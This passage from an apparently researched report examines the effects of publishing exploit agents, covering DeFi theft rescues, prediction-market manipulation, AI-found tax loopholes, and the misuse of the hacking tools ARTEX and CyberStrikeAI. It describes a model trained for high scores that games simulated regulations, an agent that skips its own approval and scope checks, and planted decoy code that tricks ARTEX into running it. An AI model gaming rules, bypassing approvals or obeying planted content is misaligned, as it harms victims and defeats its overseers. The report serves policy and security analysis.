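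The copying probably changed who got the money more than how much Nomad lost, since the original thieves could have kept going until the bridge was empty. With hundreds of people taking part, the money disappeared faster, leaving less time to stop the losses, but some of the people who took it intended to give it back. They and others returned more than $30 million, about a sixth of the total, after Nomad offered to let them keep 10 percent.

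Software can copy an attack before the attack has succeeded. In *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (2023), Qin, Chaliasos and colleagues used a year of past blockchain data to test a program that imitates other people's profitable transactions. They estimated that it could have made $148.96 million on Ethereum and $42.70 million on BNB Smart Chain, another blockchain. These sums aren't all from thefts, because it copied any profitable transaction. The program imitated 13 known DeFi attacks on Ethereum and 22 on BNB Smart Chain.

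The program contained no language model, so automated copying was possible before AI agents could find flaws for themselves. The results assume that no rival was running a similar program. If several imitators competed, most of the profit would go to whoever sells places in the block, as it does in arbitrage.

Qin, Chaliasos and colleagues suggest that the people who produce blocks could copy a thief's pending transaction, take the money first and then return it. This works only if they see the attack in time, and thieves can hide it until the money is gone by using the same private channels that protect ordinary users from sandwich trades. Copying works equally well against a rescuer who sends a transaction through the public queue.

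### Rescues and returned money

Bot operators and security companies have carried out such rescues. During attacks on the exchange Curve in July 2023, the operator of an MEV bot known as c0ffeebabe.eth took funds before an attacker could and later returned 2,879 ether, worth about $5.4 million. In March 2023, BlockSec saw an attack on the lending service ParaSpace fail, used the same flaw to take about $5 million before the attacker could, and returned it. Both rescuers needed a working exploit within minutes, which is an argument for giving defenders capable tools.

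Rescues and thefts are not always easy to tell apart. In September 2026, people who called themselves white-hats took 4,000 bitcoin, worth $320 million, from Liquid Network, which supports a coin pegged to bitcoin. Greig (2026) reports in *‘White hat’ hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft* that they told the operator, Blockstream, to fix a bug before they would return the money. After negotiating through messages on the blockchain, they returned most of it and kept 598.5 bitcoin, or 15 percent, as a reward.

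If the bug was real, depositors may have been lucky that these people found it first. But Blockstream had to negotiate with people who already held the money, so its agreement doesn't show that the reward was fair. Someone compiling loss totals could record the case as a theft of $320 million, a theft of $47 million or no theft. The $320 million difference between the highest and lowest figures equals a quarter of the losses EconoTimes reports for those three months.

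Attackers who don't claim to be white-hats sometimes make similar deals. Sypalo and Syrotin list three cases from the first half of 2026, involving Resolv Labs, TAC and Rhea Finance, in which the attackers kept about 10 percent and returned the rest. A bounty paid after a theft can save users most of their money, but it also lets attackers keep some of it if they decide that laundering the full amount is too risky.

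Most victims get nothing back. Sypalo and Syrotin recorded recoveries in 16 of 224 incidents in the first half of 2026, covering 10.9 percent of the value stolen, up from 5 of 119 incidents and 4.6 percent of the value a year earlier. CertiK counted $115 million frozen or returned in the first half of 2026, about 9 percent of the losses it recorded. Sypalo and Syrotin link the improvement to faster public disclosure, since the average time between a theft and its disclosure fell from 37.2 hours to 17.7, though they say other causes may have contributed.

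A few large interventions strongly affect these percentages. After the Kelp theft, a council with emergency powers over the Arbitrum network moved $71 million out of the attacker's reach. In October, companies and authorities froze or returned $3.03 billion of the $6.5 billion in losses that CertiK counted, including about $2.85 billion frozen after the Binance theft. Frozen money isn't yet back with its owners, and freezing depends on someone being able and willing to do it. Circle, which issues USDC, would not freeze tokens taken from Drift without a request from law enforcement or a court order.

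A fast response can limit losses even when nobody recovers the stolen money. When an attacker took $10.7 million from THORChain, a trading network, automatic monitoring stopped trading within minutes, and the network covered the loss from its own funds. An agent that monitors for attacks can protect users without being able to carry out a theft.

Reporting a flaw before anyone takes money is safer for users, but it usually pays much less than exploiting the flaw. Immunefi's platform paid researchers about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs in the first half of 2026, an average of roughly $16,000 per bug. The people who took the bitcoin from Liquid kept more than three times that $13.45 million from one flaw. Some projects now use safe-harbour agreements to set the terms of a rescue in advance, including the reward and where a white-hat hacker should send the money.

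## Evidence from prediction markets, retail prices and legal loopholes

Exploit agents could also target prediction markets, mistaken prices in shops, and gaps in tax law and other rules. The evidence is strongest for prediction markets because Polymarket, one of the largest, records its trades on a public blockchain. Evidence about mistaken prices comes mostly from news reports and sellers' own accounts. For legal loopholes, researchers have tested what language models can find, but these tests don't show how often taxpayers or their advisers use them.

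### Arbitrage between prediction contracts

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. On Polymarket, a YES contract pays $1 if the event happens and a NO contract pays $1 if it doesn't. If exactly one of several candidates must win an election, a set of one YES contract on each pays $1 in total. Suppose there are three candidates and their YES contracts cost 45, 30 and 20 cents. A trader who buys all three pays 95 cents and is certain to receive $1. A full set of NO contracts pays $2, because two of the candidates must lose, so a trader can also profit if that set costs less than $2.

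Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for people who had made such trades in markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. They grouped the trades each account made within about an hour and compared the cost with the guaranteed payout. They estimate the total profit at $39.6 million. About $29 million came from contracts on several outcomes of one event, and most of the rest from trading YES and NO contracts on a single outcome. The most successful account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, and the top ten together made $8.2 million. Saguillo and colleagues call some large accounts bot-like because they traded so often, but frequent trading is only weak evidence of automation and no evidence that the accounts used a language model.

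Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, use a stricter method and estimate a much smaller profit for the same year, $291,424. They counted a trade only if they could see how the trader had secured the profit. Some traders used a Polymarket function that converts NO contracts into cash and YES contracts, within about ten seconds of buying the NO contracts. Others completed a full set of contracts within ten minutes. The researchers left out trades in the YES and NO contracts of a single outcome because Polymarket's lists of orders for the two are mirror images. They found only 20 mismatches in a week of data with 308 million messages.

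The lower figure is probably closer to what a fast arbitrage bot could have earned. Someone who buys YES and waits 50 minutes to buy NO risks a price change in between, and may have profited from luck or good judgment. But the stricter method misses traders who took longer than ten minutes to complete a set, or who safely skipped a candidate with almost no chance of winning.

Profits per trade have also shrunk. The median conversion earned about $1 until July 2024, 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents in early 2026. The theory of copied strategies predicts such a decline as competition increases, but Gebele and colleagues say that changes in the mix of markets and the amount of trading may also have contributed.

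An AI agent's main advantage over a simple bot would be that it can read the contracts and notice when two markets are logically connected. For example, a candidate who wins a state by five points has also won the state. Saguillo and colleagues used a small model with published weights to search 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 American election for such connections. It labeled 1,576 pairs as dependent, but only 13 passed automatic and manual checks, and traders had made only about $95,000 from them. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it couldn't make the opportunities larger.

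Polymarket's design may affect these price gaps more than the number of bots does. The conversion function lets traders who buy underpriced NO contracts recover much of their money immediately. There is no equivalent function for YES contracts, so traders who buy an underpriced set of them must usually wait for the event, which can take months. In order data from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes of profitable underpricing in sets of YES contracts and 36 in NO contracts. They built a prototype of the missing function. It would need an accurate list of which outcomes are still possible, since otherwise a trader could use it to create contracts with no money behind them.

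### Trading to change the result of a bet

Arbitrage brings related prices into agreement, but a trader can also profit by moving the price that determines which contracts pay.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. Polymarket took both prices from Chainlink, a service that combines data from many exchanges. Anyone holding the contract could try to change the result by buying or selling Bitcoin just before the period ended.

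After the contract launched in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50 percent. The increase was largest when the bet was close to even, which is when a small push is most likely to change the result. In those periods, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a reaction to real news would usually last.

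Dai and colleagues labeled as manipulated the tenth of periods, about 1,600, with the largest late bursts of trading relative to the rest of the period. When a burst went against a side priced at a 90 percent or higher chance of winning, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal periods. This alone isn't strong evidence of manipulation, because a burst of honest trading would also overturn some bets. The price reversals and their appearance after the contract launched are harder to explain innocently. Hedging doesn't explain the overturned bets well, since someone who has sold a nearly decided contract has almost no risk left to offset.

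About 243,000 accounts traded the contract. Of these, 821 together made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods, and market makers, the professionals who continuously offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million. Dai and colleagues identified the manipulators by their profits, so some of the 821 may just have been lucky.

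The data from Dai and colleagues don't show what software these accounts used. An agent could easily time the trades, but a person who downloaded one would still need a lot of money. When the researchers checked for hedging, they found net order flow of roughly $1.7 million in the last ten seconds. Pushing the price costs less when trading is thin, and 56 percent of the manipulated periods fell overnight, compared with 40 percent of normal ones. It would also cost less for an asset that trades less than Bitcoin.

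### Two changes to the contract

Dai and colleagues examined two remedies, a longer contract and an averaged settlement price. Their model shows why a longer contract helps. Each order before the final push comes from an informed trader with probability π, who trades toward the asset's true value, or otherwise from someone who buys or sells at random. With an even number of orders n, a final push can change the result only if buys and sells have balanced exactly. The probability of that is

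C(n, n/2) × ((1 − π²)/4)^(n/2)

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to arrange equal numbers of buys and sells. If π is 0.2, the probability is 48 percent after two orders, 20 percent after ten and 1 percent after a hundred.

If the contract settles on the average price over 60 seconds instead of the final price, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. Polymarket introduced averaging on August 7, 2026, and extended it to 60 seconds for the five-minute contract a week later. The table compares trading in the last ten seconds with the period before Polymarket offered such contracts.

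| Contract | Settlement price | Increase in order imbalance | Increase in price movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, February to April 2026 | Single price | 50% | 15% |
| Five minutes, May to August 2026 | Single price | 30% | 7% |
| Five minutes, August to October 2026 | 60-second average | 13% | None detected |
| Fifteen minutes, October 2025 to February 2026 | Single price | 7% | None detected |

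In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts that met the study's definition of a manipulator made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. In the 79 days from August 14, they made $8,000. Accounts chosen for their past profits would probably have done worse anyway, but they are unlikely to have lost almost all their advantage by chance. Dai and colleagues also found no sign that manipulators responded by spreading their trades over the full minute.

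The researchers posted the first version of their paper on June 30, and Polymarket announced the change on July 30, two weeks after Bloomberg reported the findings. The timing doesn't show that the paper caused the change, but it suggests that the paper helped. The researchers had published a description of the flaw and evidence of who was losing money, but not a bot that could exploit the flaw. Polymarket could fix it by changing one rule, as a software company can fix a bug with a patch.

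No single rule can fix thin trading in prediction contracts. Combined monthly volume on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, but a large total can include many contracts that hardly trade. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that patchy trading in contracts on financial events causes unusually large price movements. An agent with little money could move such a price and mislead people who treat it as a forecast.

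Earlier research was more reassuring about this kind of manipulation. Dai and colleagues cite studies in which attempts to distort prediction market prices quickly failed, and a model in which manipulators can make prices more accurate by attracting better-informed traders. Those studies mostly concerned events such as elections, which traders can't change by placing an order. They also assume that other traders have the time and money to respond, which is less realistic in a market that few people watch.

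### Mistaken prices in online shops

In a well-documented case from 2014, a fault on Amazon's British site led to mass buying at mistaken prices. On the evening of December 12, RepricerExpress, a tool that automatically keeps sellers' prices competitive, cut some prices to as little as a penny for about an hour, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). The fault affected more than 2,000 independent sellers, according to Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company*.

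Amazon told Business Insider that it had immediately cancelled the vast majority of the mispriced orders, at no cost to the sellers. Sellers lost money on goods that had already shipped. The owner of Go2Games, a video game retailer, told Channel 4 News that the company had shipped goods worth £10,990.78. *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (Smith, 2014) reports that some sellers lost up to $30,000. One seller claimed to have lost £100,000 of stock within two hours, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*, but that figure may include orders Amazon later cancelled.

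Sellers' losses depended more on how quickly goods were shipped than on how low the price was. A commentator at Practical Ecommerce said that sellers who used Amazon's warehouses had suffered most. Amazon packs and sends those orders, so the seller has little chance to stop them. Sellers who shipped their own goods had more time to notice the error.

Automation caused the mistake, but people seem to have done much of the buying. ChannelX, which covers online selling, said that members of the public had bought things they didn't want or need. These shoppers had heard about the fault while it was happening. An agent that checked prices all day could find a mistake before anyone mentioned it and place orders while its owner slept.

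Evidence that bots already do this is much weaker. *URGENT*, an anonymous, undated post on Amazon's seller forum, describes a £599 product listed at £10 for one minute. Somebody bought 30 units, and 18 had shipped by the time of the post. The seller put the possible loss at more than £17,700, roughly the discount on all 30 units, but the discount on the 18 that shipped comes to about £10,600. The seller blamed bots because the orders came so quickly, but nobody appears to have confirmed this. Companies that sell bot detection could supply broader estimates, but they profit from making the problem look large, so their figures would need independent checks.

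Retailers often refuse to honor obvious pricing mistakes. The Conversation describes shops that don't fulfill orders placed at a mistaken price and instead send the customer an explanation with a small gift. Whether a shop may refuse depends on the law and the terms of sale. A shop can also prevent most of the damage by setting a minimum price that its repricing tool cannot override and by holding unusually cheap orders for a person to check. Neither safeguard requires an AI agent, so a published agent that searches for mistaken prices would offer sellers little they couldn't get more cheaply.

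### Why rules may be easy targets

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that AI will find and exploit weaknesses in social, economic and political systems as well as in computers. In a summary for the Belfer Center, the Harvard research center that published the essay, Schneier compares a tax code to software because it takes facts about a taxpayer as inputs and produces an amount owed. In this comparison, loopholes are flaws in the software, tax avoidance strategies are exploits, and the accountants and lawyers who find loopholes are hackers.

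Schneier expects AI to make the search for loopholes much faster. Work that takes people months or years might take a computer days or even seconds, according to a passage quoted in *When AI Becomes the Hacker*. Legislatures and regulators would still need time to agree on a response, so open loopholes would accumulate if an AI found them faster than lawmakers and regulators could close them.

An agent might exploit loopholes without being asked to. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* recounts Schneier's example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose programmer wanted it to avoid objects and rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors. The robot found a way to hit things without triggering the sensors. Similarly, an agent asked only to reduce a tax bill might produce a plan that defeats the purpose of the law.

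In a later essay, *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?*, Schneier predicted that the AI that finds new tax loopholes would belong to a multinational financial company and work for its clients. That is a reason to publish such tools, since tax authorities and independent researchers could then use them too. But publication would also make aggressive tax planning available to people who could never have afforded those companies' advice. This could be fairer, but the government would lose more revenue if most of them used the same loophole before anyone closed it.

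### Checking tax laws before they pass

*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed software that would look for tax loopholes before a rule takes effect. Congressional staff could run it on a draft bill, the IRS (the American tax authority) on a draft regulation, and a judge's clerk on a draft opinion. The software would compare the draft with existing tax law and flag ways the two might combine to let somebody avoid tax.

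Checking one draft for loopholes is much easier than searching all of tax law. Suppose there are 100,000 statutes, rulings and other sources of tax law, and each loophole combines two of them. A new source adds 100,000 pairs to check, while the existing sources form about 5 billion. The drafters therefore have about one fifty-thousandth as many pairs to check as someone searching existing law. A smart contract's developer has a similar advantage before launch.

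A loophole can be much more expensive if it is found after a rule takes effect rather than before. Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe a 1974 IRS ruling that the accounting firm PwC later combined with another provision to help clients bring home foreign cash without paying American tax. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, after the strategy came to light. If someone had warned the IRS in 1974, it might have prevented the problem by adding one sentence to the ruling.

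In case private advisers build such software first, the proposal would also require taxpayers to report any strategy that they or their advisers had found with AI tools unavailable to the general public. This would help the IRS notice strategies that large firms sell quietly, but it wouldn't cover strategies found with an open-source agent, because anyone can download one. Covering those would take a different rule, perhaps one based on the strategy itself rather than on how it was found.

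### What language models have found so far

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), the same researchers, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, later tested whether language models could devise tax strategies. They used 36 known American strategies, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify. For each one, they gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a complete strategy. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview worked, compared with 7 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

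One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. The researchers searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources without finding it. The model had received the relevant law, so it didn't have to search the whole tax code for a promising place to start. In an article summarized in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), the same researchers write that they believe the strategy is the first publicly disclosed case of its kind.

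The models were much worse at recognizing strategies that fail. The researchers changed one step in each known strategy so that it no longer worked. OpenAI's o3 rated 12 of the 36 altered strategies as legally arguable, compared with 14 for Gemini 2.5 and 20 for Claude 4. The models' grades for newly generated strategies also agreed poorly with the expert's. A user without legal training would therefore receive several bad strategies for each good one and have no reliable way to tell them apart. Many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, so checking the strategies could cost far more than generating them.

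Blair-Stanek and colleagues published their code and 5 of the 36 strategies. They shared all 36 with IRS researchers and withheld the other 31 from the public, partly to keep them from people who want to help taxpayers avoid tax. But they also published the apparently new strategy and the prompt that produced it. This lets lawmakers and other experts check the claim, and lets taxpayers try the strategy before anyone closes the loophole. The 31 withheld strategies came from public records of schemes that the authorities mostly already knew about, so the new one may have been more sensitive than those.

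Other tests from the same period also found that models were useful but unreliable. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) tested six leading models on expert-written legal puzzles, and even the best had only modest success. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o found a known inconsistency in the American tax code in only one of the three ways it was prompted. *TaxPraBen* (2026), a test based on Chinese tax practice, found that models often proposed reasonable plans but got the calculations wrong.

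A program that applies fixed rules could help with such errors. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) presents a prototype that searches for avoidance schemes in tax rules rewritten as formal logic. The computer applies the rules exactly, but someone has to translate them correctly first. In a published agent, a language model could suggest a strategy and a separate program could check the arithmetic. Most of these tests used models that are now well out of date, so their success rates probably understate what a current model could do with such a harness.

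The most worrying newer result comes from Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, including 32 based on real regulations with later fixes removed. They then trained a language model with published weights to write plans that a simulator would score highly in each system, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and continued training.

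The trained model found 61 percent of the historical loopholes, and 91 percent of its strategies matched a real one. The untrained model found 54 percent with the same number of attempts, so training accounts for only a small part of the success. Both versions may also have read about the real loopholes before the test. In the systems based on invented worlds, about a third of the trained model's strategies matched none of the loopholes the researchers had planted. These strategies are new but may not work, and another language model rated their feasibility below 2 out of 4 on average.

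Safety training did little to prevent this. Models often refused prompts that openly asked for something harmful, but rarely refused prompts that asked for the highest score. Someone could therefore build a loophole-finding agent without mentioning loopholes, and a model provider would have trouble telling the agent's users from people with ordinary tax questions.

Closing loopholes helped only for a while, because each new rule led the model to look for subtler loopholes. This supports Schneier's concern about speed, especially since Liu and colleagues added a rule after every successful round, far faster than any legislature could. However, their test of success is easier to pass than a real court's, because judges can reject a tax strategy that follows the wording of the law but has no purpose except to avoid tax. The taxpayer may then owe penalties as well as the tax.

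## What happened after agents were published

Developers have published many agents that trade and several that break into computer networks, so researchers can observe some effects of publication instead of simulating them. The trading agents have mostly done less than their descriptions suggest, and there is little evidence that they earned money for ordinary users. The hacking agents worked, and attackers were using one of them within weeks of its release. Copies of it kept circulating after its developer withdrew it.

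### Trading agents that can't place an order

Wang and Saxena assessed 15 trading agents from academic papers. Seven of the research teams had released code, but none of the releases can place an order. Each produces a decision to buy or sell, and the user has to write the code that sends it to a broker or an exchange.

The missing connection to a trading account is a weak safeguard, because many brokers and exchanges publish instructions for connecting software, and a language model can follow them. There is also plenty of demand for trading agents. Robinhood, an American broker, had reported more than 150,000 accounts for them by September 2026.

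A user who adds the connection still has no loss limit outside the model. Four of the releases also lack a component that their paper or documentation describes. QuantAgent's code, for example, doesn't include its risk agent. Two releases run model-written code directly on the user's computer, without a sandbox (an isolated space that limits what a program can reach). If a malicious web page misled one of these agents, it could do much more damage than a bad trade would.

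Wang and Saxena rated the papers and the code separately, and the two ratings matched in only 39 of 63 cases. The code was sometimes better than the paper and sometimes worse, so anyone choosing a published design has to inspect the code, though few users are likely to. Developers copy a handful of designs, so one missing safeguard can end up in many agents. The most popular academic design has more than 100,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

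### Who profited from DeFi investment agents

In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) studied agents that manage or advise on investments in decentralized finance (DeFi). Of about 1,900 crypto projects labeled as AI, they classified 1,035 as DeFi trading or investment agents. They examined ten closely, and only three of these traded with pooled money. Two followed passive strategies such as earning interest, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Even where an agent's account was public, the researchers couldn't tell whether software or a person had started each trade.

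The study also covered 11 agent treasuries on Solana, whose projects had sold tokens to the public. The treasuries still had more than $30 million in paper gains, while the 925,323 token holders had a combined net loss of $191.7 million, or about $207 each on average. The top 1 percent of wallets, roughly 9,250, took 81.4 percent of all gains, or $1.81 billion. This implies that the winners made about $2.2 billion in total and the losers lost about $2.4 billion. The median return was negative on every platform.

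Most of these losses probably didn't come from bad trades by the agents. A token's price depends on what the next buyer will pay, and some tokens had a total market value more than 10,000 times the assets the agent managed. On average, the tokens fell 93 percent from their peaks, while meme coins in general were also collapsing. Two of the three researchers work for Pantera Capital, which invests in crypto, and the third works for a blockchain company, so they had little reason to make the results look worse than they were.

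Yu and colleagues left out trading bots that people run for themselves, which are closer to what someone who downloads an agent would get. Their study therefore shows the danger of buying a stake in an agent more clearly than the danger of running one.

One side effect of publication is that a free framework makes it cheap to launch something that looks like a trading agent and sell tokens in it, whether or not it trades. Many of the agents ran on ElizaOS, an open-source framework. Its core has no trading ability, so developers add it through optional plugins, of which there are more than 90. Outsiders can't see which plugins a particular agent uses.

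### Whether users gain an edge

Nobody appears to have measured the profits of everyone who downloaded a particular trading agent, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. ElizaOS's own developers told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight and specialized information. Yu and colleagues also cite a test in which most language model agents did worse over four months than someone who bought and held American stocks. In another test, the design of the system around the model affected profits more than the choice of model did.

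Despite that last result, downloading a good harness may not give a trader an advantage, because rivals can download it too, as Flashbots warned about its example arbitrage bot. The tests used models that are now out of date. Newer ones may trade better, but rivals can connect those too.

Publishing an agent can put its users at a disadvantage. If rivals know that the agent buys whenever a certain signal appears, they can buy first and sell to it at a higher price. Agents with public wallets have a similar problem because anyone can watch their trades. Yu and colleagues cite a proof that an investment algorithm run for a group can't be economically fair to its members without losing some profit to arbitrage.

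A published agent may still save its user time, or replace worse habits such as trading on rumors. Its developer could test this by recruiting volunteers when they download the agent and comparing all of them, including those who quit, with people who held the same assets. Without such a comparison, the public mostly hears from users who made money.

### How hacking agents differ from market bots

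Hacking agents are the closest recent precedent for publishing agents that exploit weaknesses in economic systems, but competition is less likely to make hacking unprofitable than arbitrage. Copies of the same arbitrage bot compete away each other's profits. Hacking agents have far more targets, and two intruders can copy the same customer records without leaving less for each other.

Hackers also need less money to start. They don't have to buy anything that might fall in value, and some don't pay for the model. Greig describes an Amazon investigation that found groups using the hacking agent ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models, then using those keys to search for more. If thieves who scan smart contracts also used stolen model access, the break-even points calculated from the price of a scan would be too high.

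An agent that drains smart contracts resembles both arbitrage bots and hacking agents. As with arbitrage, once one user takes the money, no one else can. As with hacking, the victims never agreed to a trade, and defenders can use the same agent to find flaws before attackers do. ARTEX is therefore a better guide to releasing a contract-draining agent than to releasing an arbitrage bot.

### ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI

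ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are open-source tools for penetration testing, in which an organization has someone attack its systems to find weaknesses. The main accounts are the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) and The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, also named both tools in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026).

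| | ARTEX | CyberStrikeAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Authorized tests within a defined scope | Tests of systems the user owns or has permission to test |
| Release | July 2026 | Already public when ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought it in late September 2026 |
| Known misuse | Since at least August 2026, in finance, government, health care and other sectors | Attacks on educational organizations in Africa and Latin America, made public in November |
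| Official warnings | FBI on November 13 and December 5; Italy and Switzerland in late November; CISA around December 1 | Italy and Switzerland in late November; CISA around December 1 |
| Withdrawal | October 8, by its developer | Late November, by ThreatBook |
| What remained | Forks, adapted versions, archived copies and a paid edition | Independent forks (there were more than 1,300 forks before the withdrawal) |

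(Greig dates ARTEX's release to August, which would make the gap before its misuse even shorter.)

Intruders using ARTEX copied the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another attack, on customers of ConnectWise's backup service, gave intruders access to more than 2,250 other organizations' accounts. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

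Both developers told users in their documentation to attack only systems they had permission to test, but users could ignore this instruction, and ARTEX's code did little to enforce it. A review by Café Security Research, described in The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026), found that ARTEX skips its own approval step for every agent and checks the permitted scope only against its own records, not against the commands the agents run. Proper checks would have kept honest testers within their scope, although criminals could have removed the checks.

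CyberStrikeAI's developers advertised human oversight and an auditable record of each test. Those features don't prevent misuse, since a criminal may also want to supervise an attack and keep records of it.

ARTEX's developer withdrew it roughly two months after the first known misuse. *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* (Cox, 2026) quotes a statement in which the developer denied any connection with the attacks, called them "entirely counter to my original intent" and promised to make the project closed-source and stop updating it. When the FBI issued its first alert five weeks later, copies were still available even though the original was gone. Cox spoke to several people who were still offering ARTEX to anyone who wanted it.

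### Counting the copies

Some people who run ARTEX leave its control panel visible on the internet, so researchers can count the panels. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported more than 1,400 in early November 2026, and the FBI cited a count of more than 1,600 from the same period. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) summarizes a count of 8,427 panels seen at any time between June 1 and November 24, including 7,596 that researchers first saw after the developer withdrew ARTEX.

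The large figure is probably a running total, so it doesn't mean that the number of active copies grew fivefold in a few weeks. It may also count a user again each time they moved to a new server. But the withdrawal didn't stop people from starting to use ARTEX. About 90 percent of the panels first appeared in the seven weeks after the withdrawal, compared with 831 in the whole period before it.

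It is harder to say whether the withdrawal slowed them down, because no similar tool that got the same publicity stayed online. News of the attacks would have attracted criminals and curious researchers, and the number of panels might have grown even faster if the original had remained available.

The counts also don't show how many users are criminals. At least a tenth of the panels in TechRadar's report were on systems with other malicious tools, but professional testers use many of the same tools as attackers. Other panels belonged to researchers, and copies on private networks don't appear in the counts. There is also no count of the weaknesses that legitimate testers found and fixed with ARTEX, so the public record covers the harm much better than the benefit.

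### Would attackers have built such tools anyway?

Developers of exploit agents often argue, as Xiao and colleagues did for SCONE-bench, that attackers already have good reason to build their own. The hacking cases give this argument some support. Anthropic says that in November 2025, eight months before ARTEX's release, it disrupted an espionage campaign in which attackers used an AI agent to coordinate the steps of an attack. CISA says hacking agents don't change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target. In December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift toward automated attacks.

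But Anthropic's account is also an argument against publishing a good harness, the code around the model. The espionage campaign used about as many techniques as attackers whom Anthropic rated as a medium risk. It stood out because of how the agent combined them, and Anthropic expects that harnesses will come to distinguish the most dangerous attackers from the rest. Publishing a good harness would give weaker attackers something they lack.

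CISA's statement is also less reassuring than it may sound, because the agency adds that these tools let attackers work faster and reach more organizations. In an invented example, a gang can break into four companies a month by hand and twenty with a published agent. The gang would have attacked somebody without the agent, but sixteen of the twenty victims would have escaped if it had no other tool. A developer who asks only whether attackers would have existed without the release overlooks these additional victims.

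The agencies also believe that the extra attackers exist. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex operations against several targets at once. Italy's cybersecurity response team makes a similar point about loosely organized attackers, and Amazon says small groups can now run several campaigns at a time. These are informed judgments, but none of these organizations has published figures on attackers' skills. Attacks with a well-known tool are also easier to recognize than attacks with private software, so ARTEX's share of the problem could look larger than it is.

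Skilled attackers used ARTEX too. According to Greig, Microsoft linked the ConnectWise attack to groups backed by the Chinese state. Such groups could surely have built something similar, but a free tool may have saved them work and helped them blend in with its other users. The release therefore probably helped them, though less than it helped beginners.

Attackers could also have chosen another tool, since officials have named Cairn, PentAGI and HexStrike alongside ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. These alternatives reduce the effect of any single release. But PentAGI and HexStrike are also open source, and Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that other people's releases excuse one's own.

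Publishing a tool early can do harm even if someone else would certainly have built it later. If a comparable tool would otherwise have appeared in January 2027, ARTEX gave attackers about six extra months. Network owners could have used that time to install patches, and depositors in a flawed smart contract could use a similar delay to withdraw their money. Developers who argue that attackers would build such tools anyway should also estimate how long that would take.

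### Risks to people who download the tools

People who download an exploit agent can become victims. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one copy of ARTEX contained a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to get in. When ThreatBook withdrew CyberStrikeAI, it warned users to question whether the remaining forks were safe. Withdrawal can increase this risk because users can no longer compare a copy with the official version.

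Scammers have offered fake trading bots for years. In 2025 the security company SentinelOne described YouTube videos that promised a free MEV bot and told viewers how to set it up. The supposed bot sent the money viewers deposited to the scammers, who took more than $900,000. The scam works well because a real bot also needs money before it can trade, and victims don't expect to understand the code.

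Other malicious software targets developers who work with crypto and AI. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) describes software packages from a fake program for blockchain start-ups. The packages stole data from Windows computers, opened a backdoor on Macs and redirected AI agents' requests to services run by the attackers. A similar package in a published trading agent could expose its user's account keys, though these packages weren't trading bots.

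Even a genuine copy of an agent can be tricked into running someone else's code. NebuSec, an AI security company, set up decoy websites and sent unmodified copies of ARTEX to attack them. The Hacker News reports that in 33 of 36 runs, ARTEX ran code that NebuSec had planted. The code ran in the same container (a walled-off part of the computer) as the operator's passwords and keys, although the researchers didn't show that it could reach the rest of the machine.

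NebuSec chose the six decoys and gave its two model setups different tasks, so the 92 percent success rate doesn't predict how many attackers a decoy would catch in practice. The decoys also contained eight texts that directly told ARTEX to do something harmful. ARTEX downloaded seven of them and obeyed none. The successful traps hid the code in ordinary work. Baldur Security, a Danish company, had a similar result in a single documented run, in which the agent at first refused to run a suspicious program, then ran it after a series of misleading error messages.

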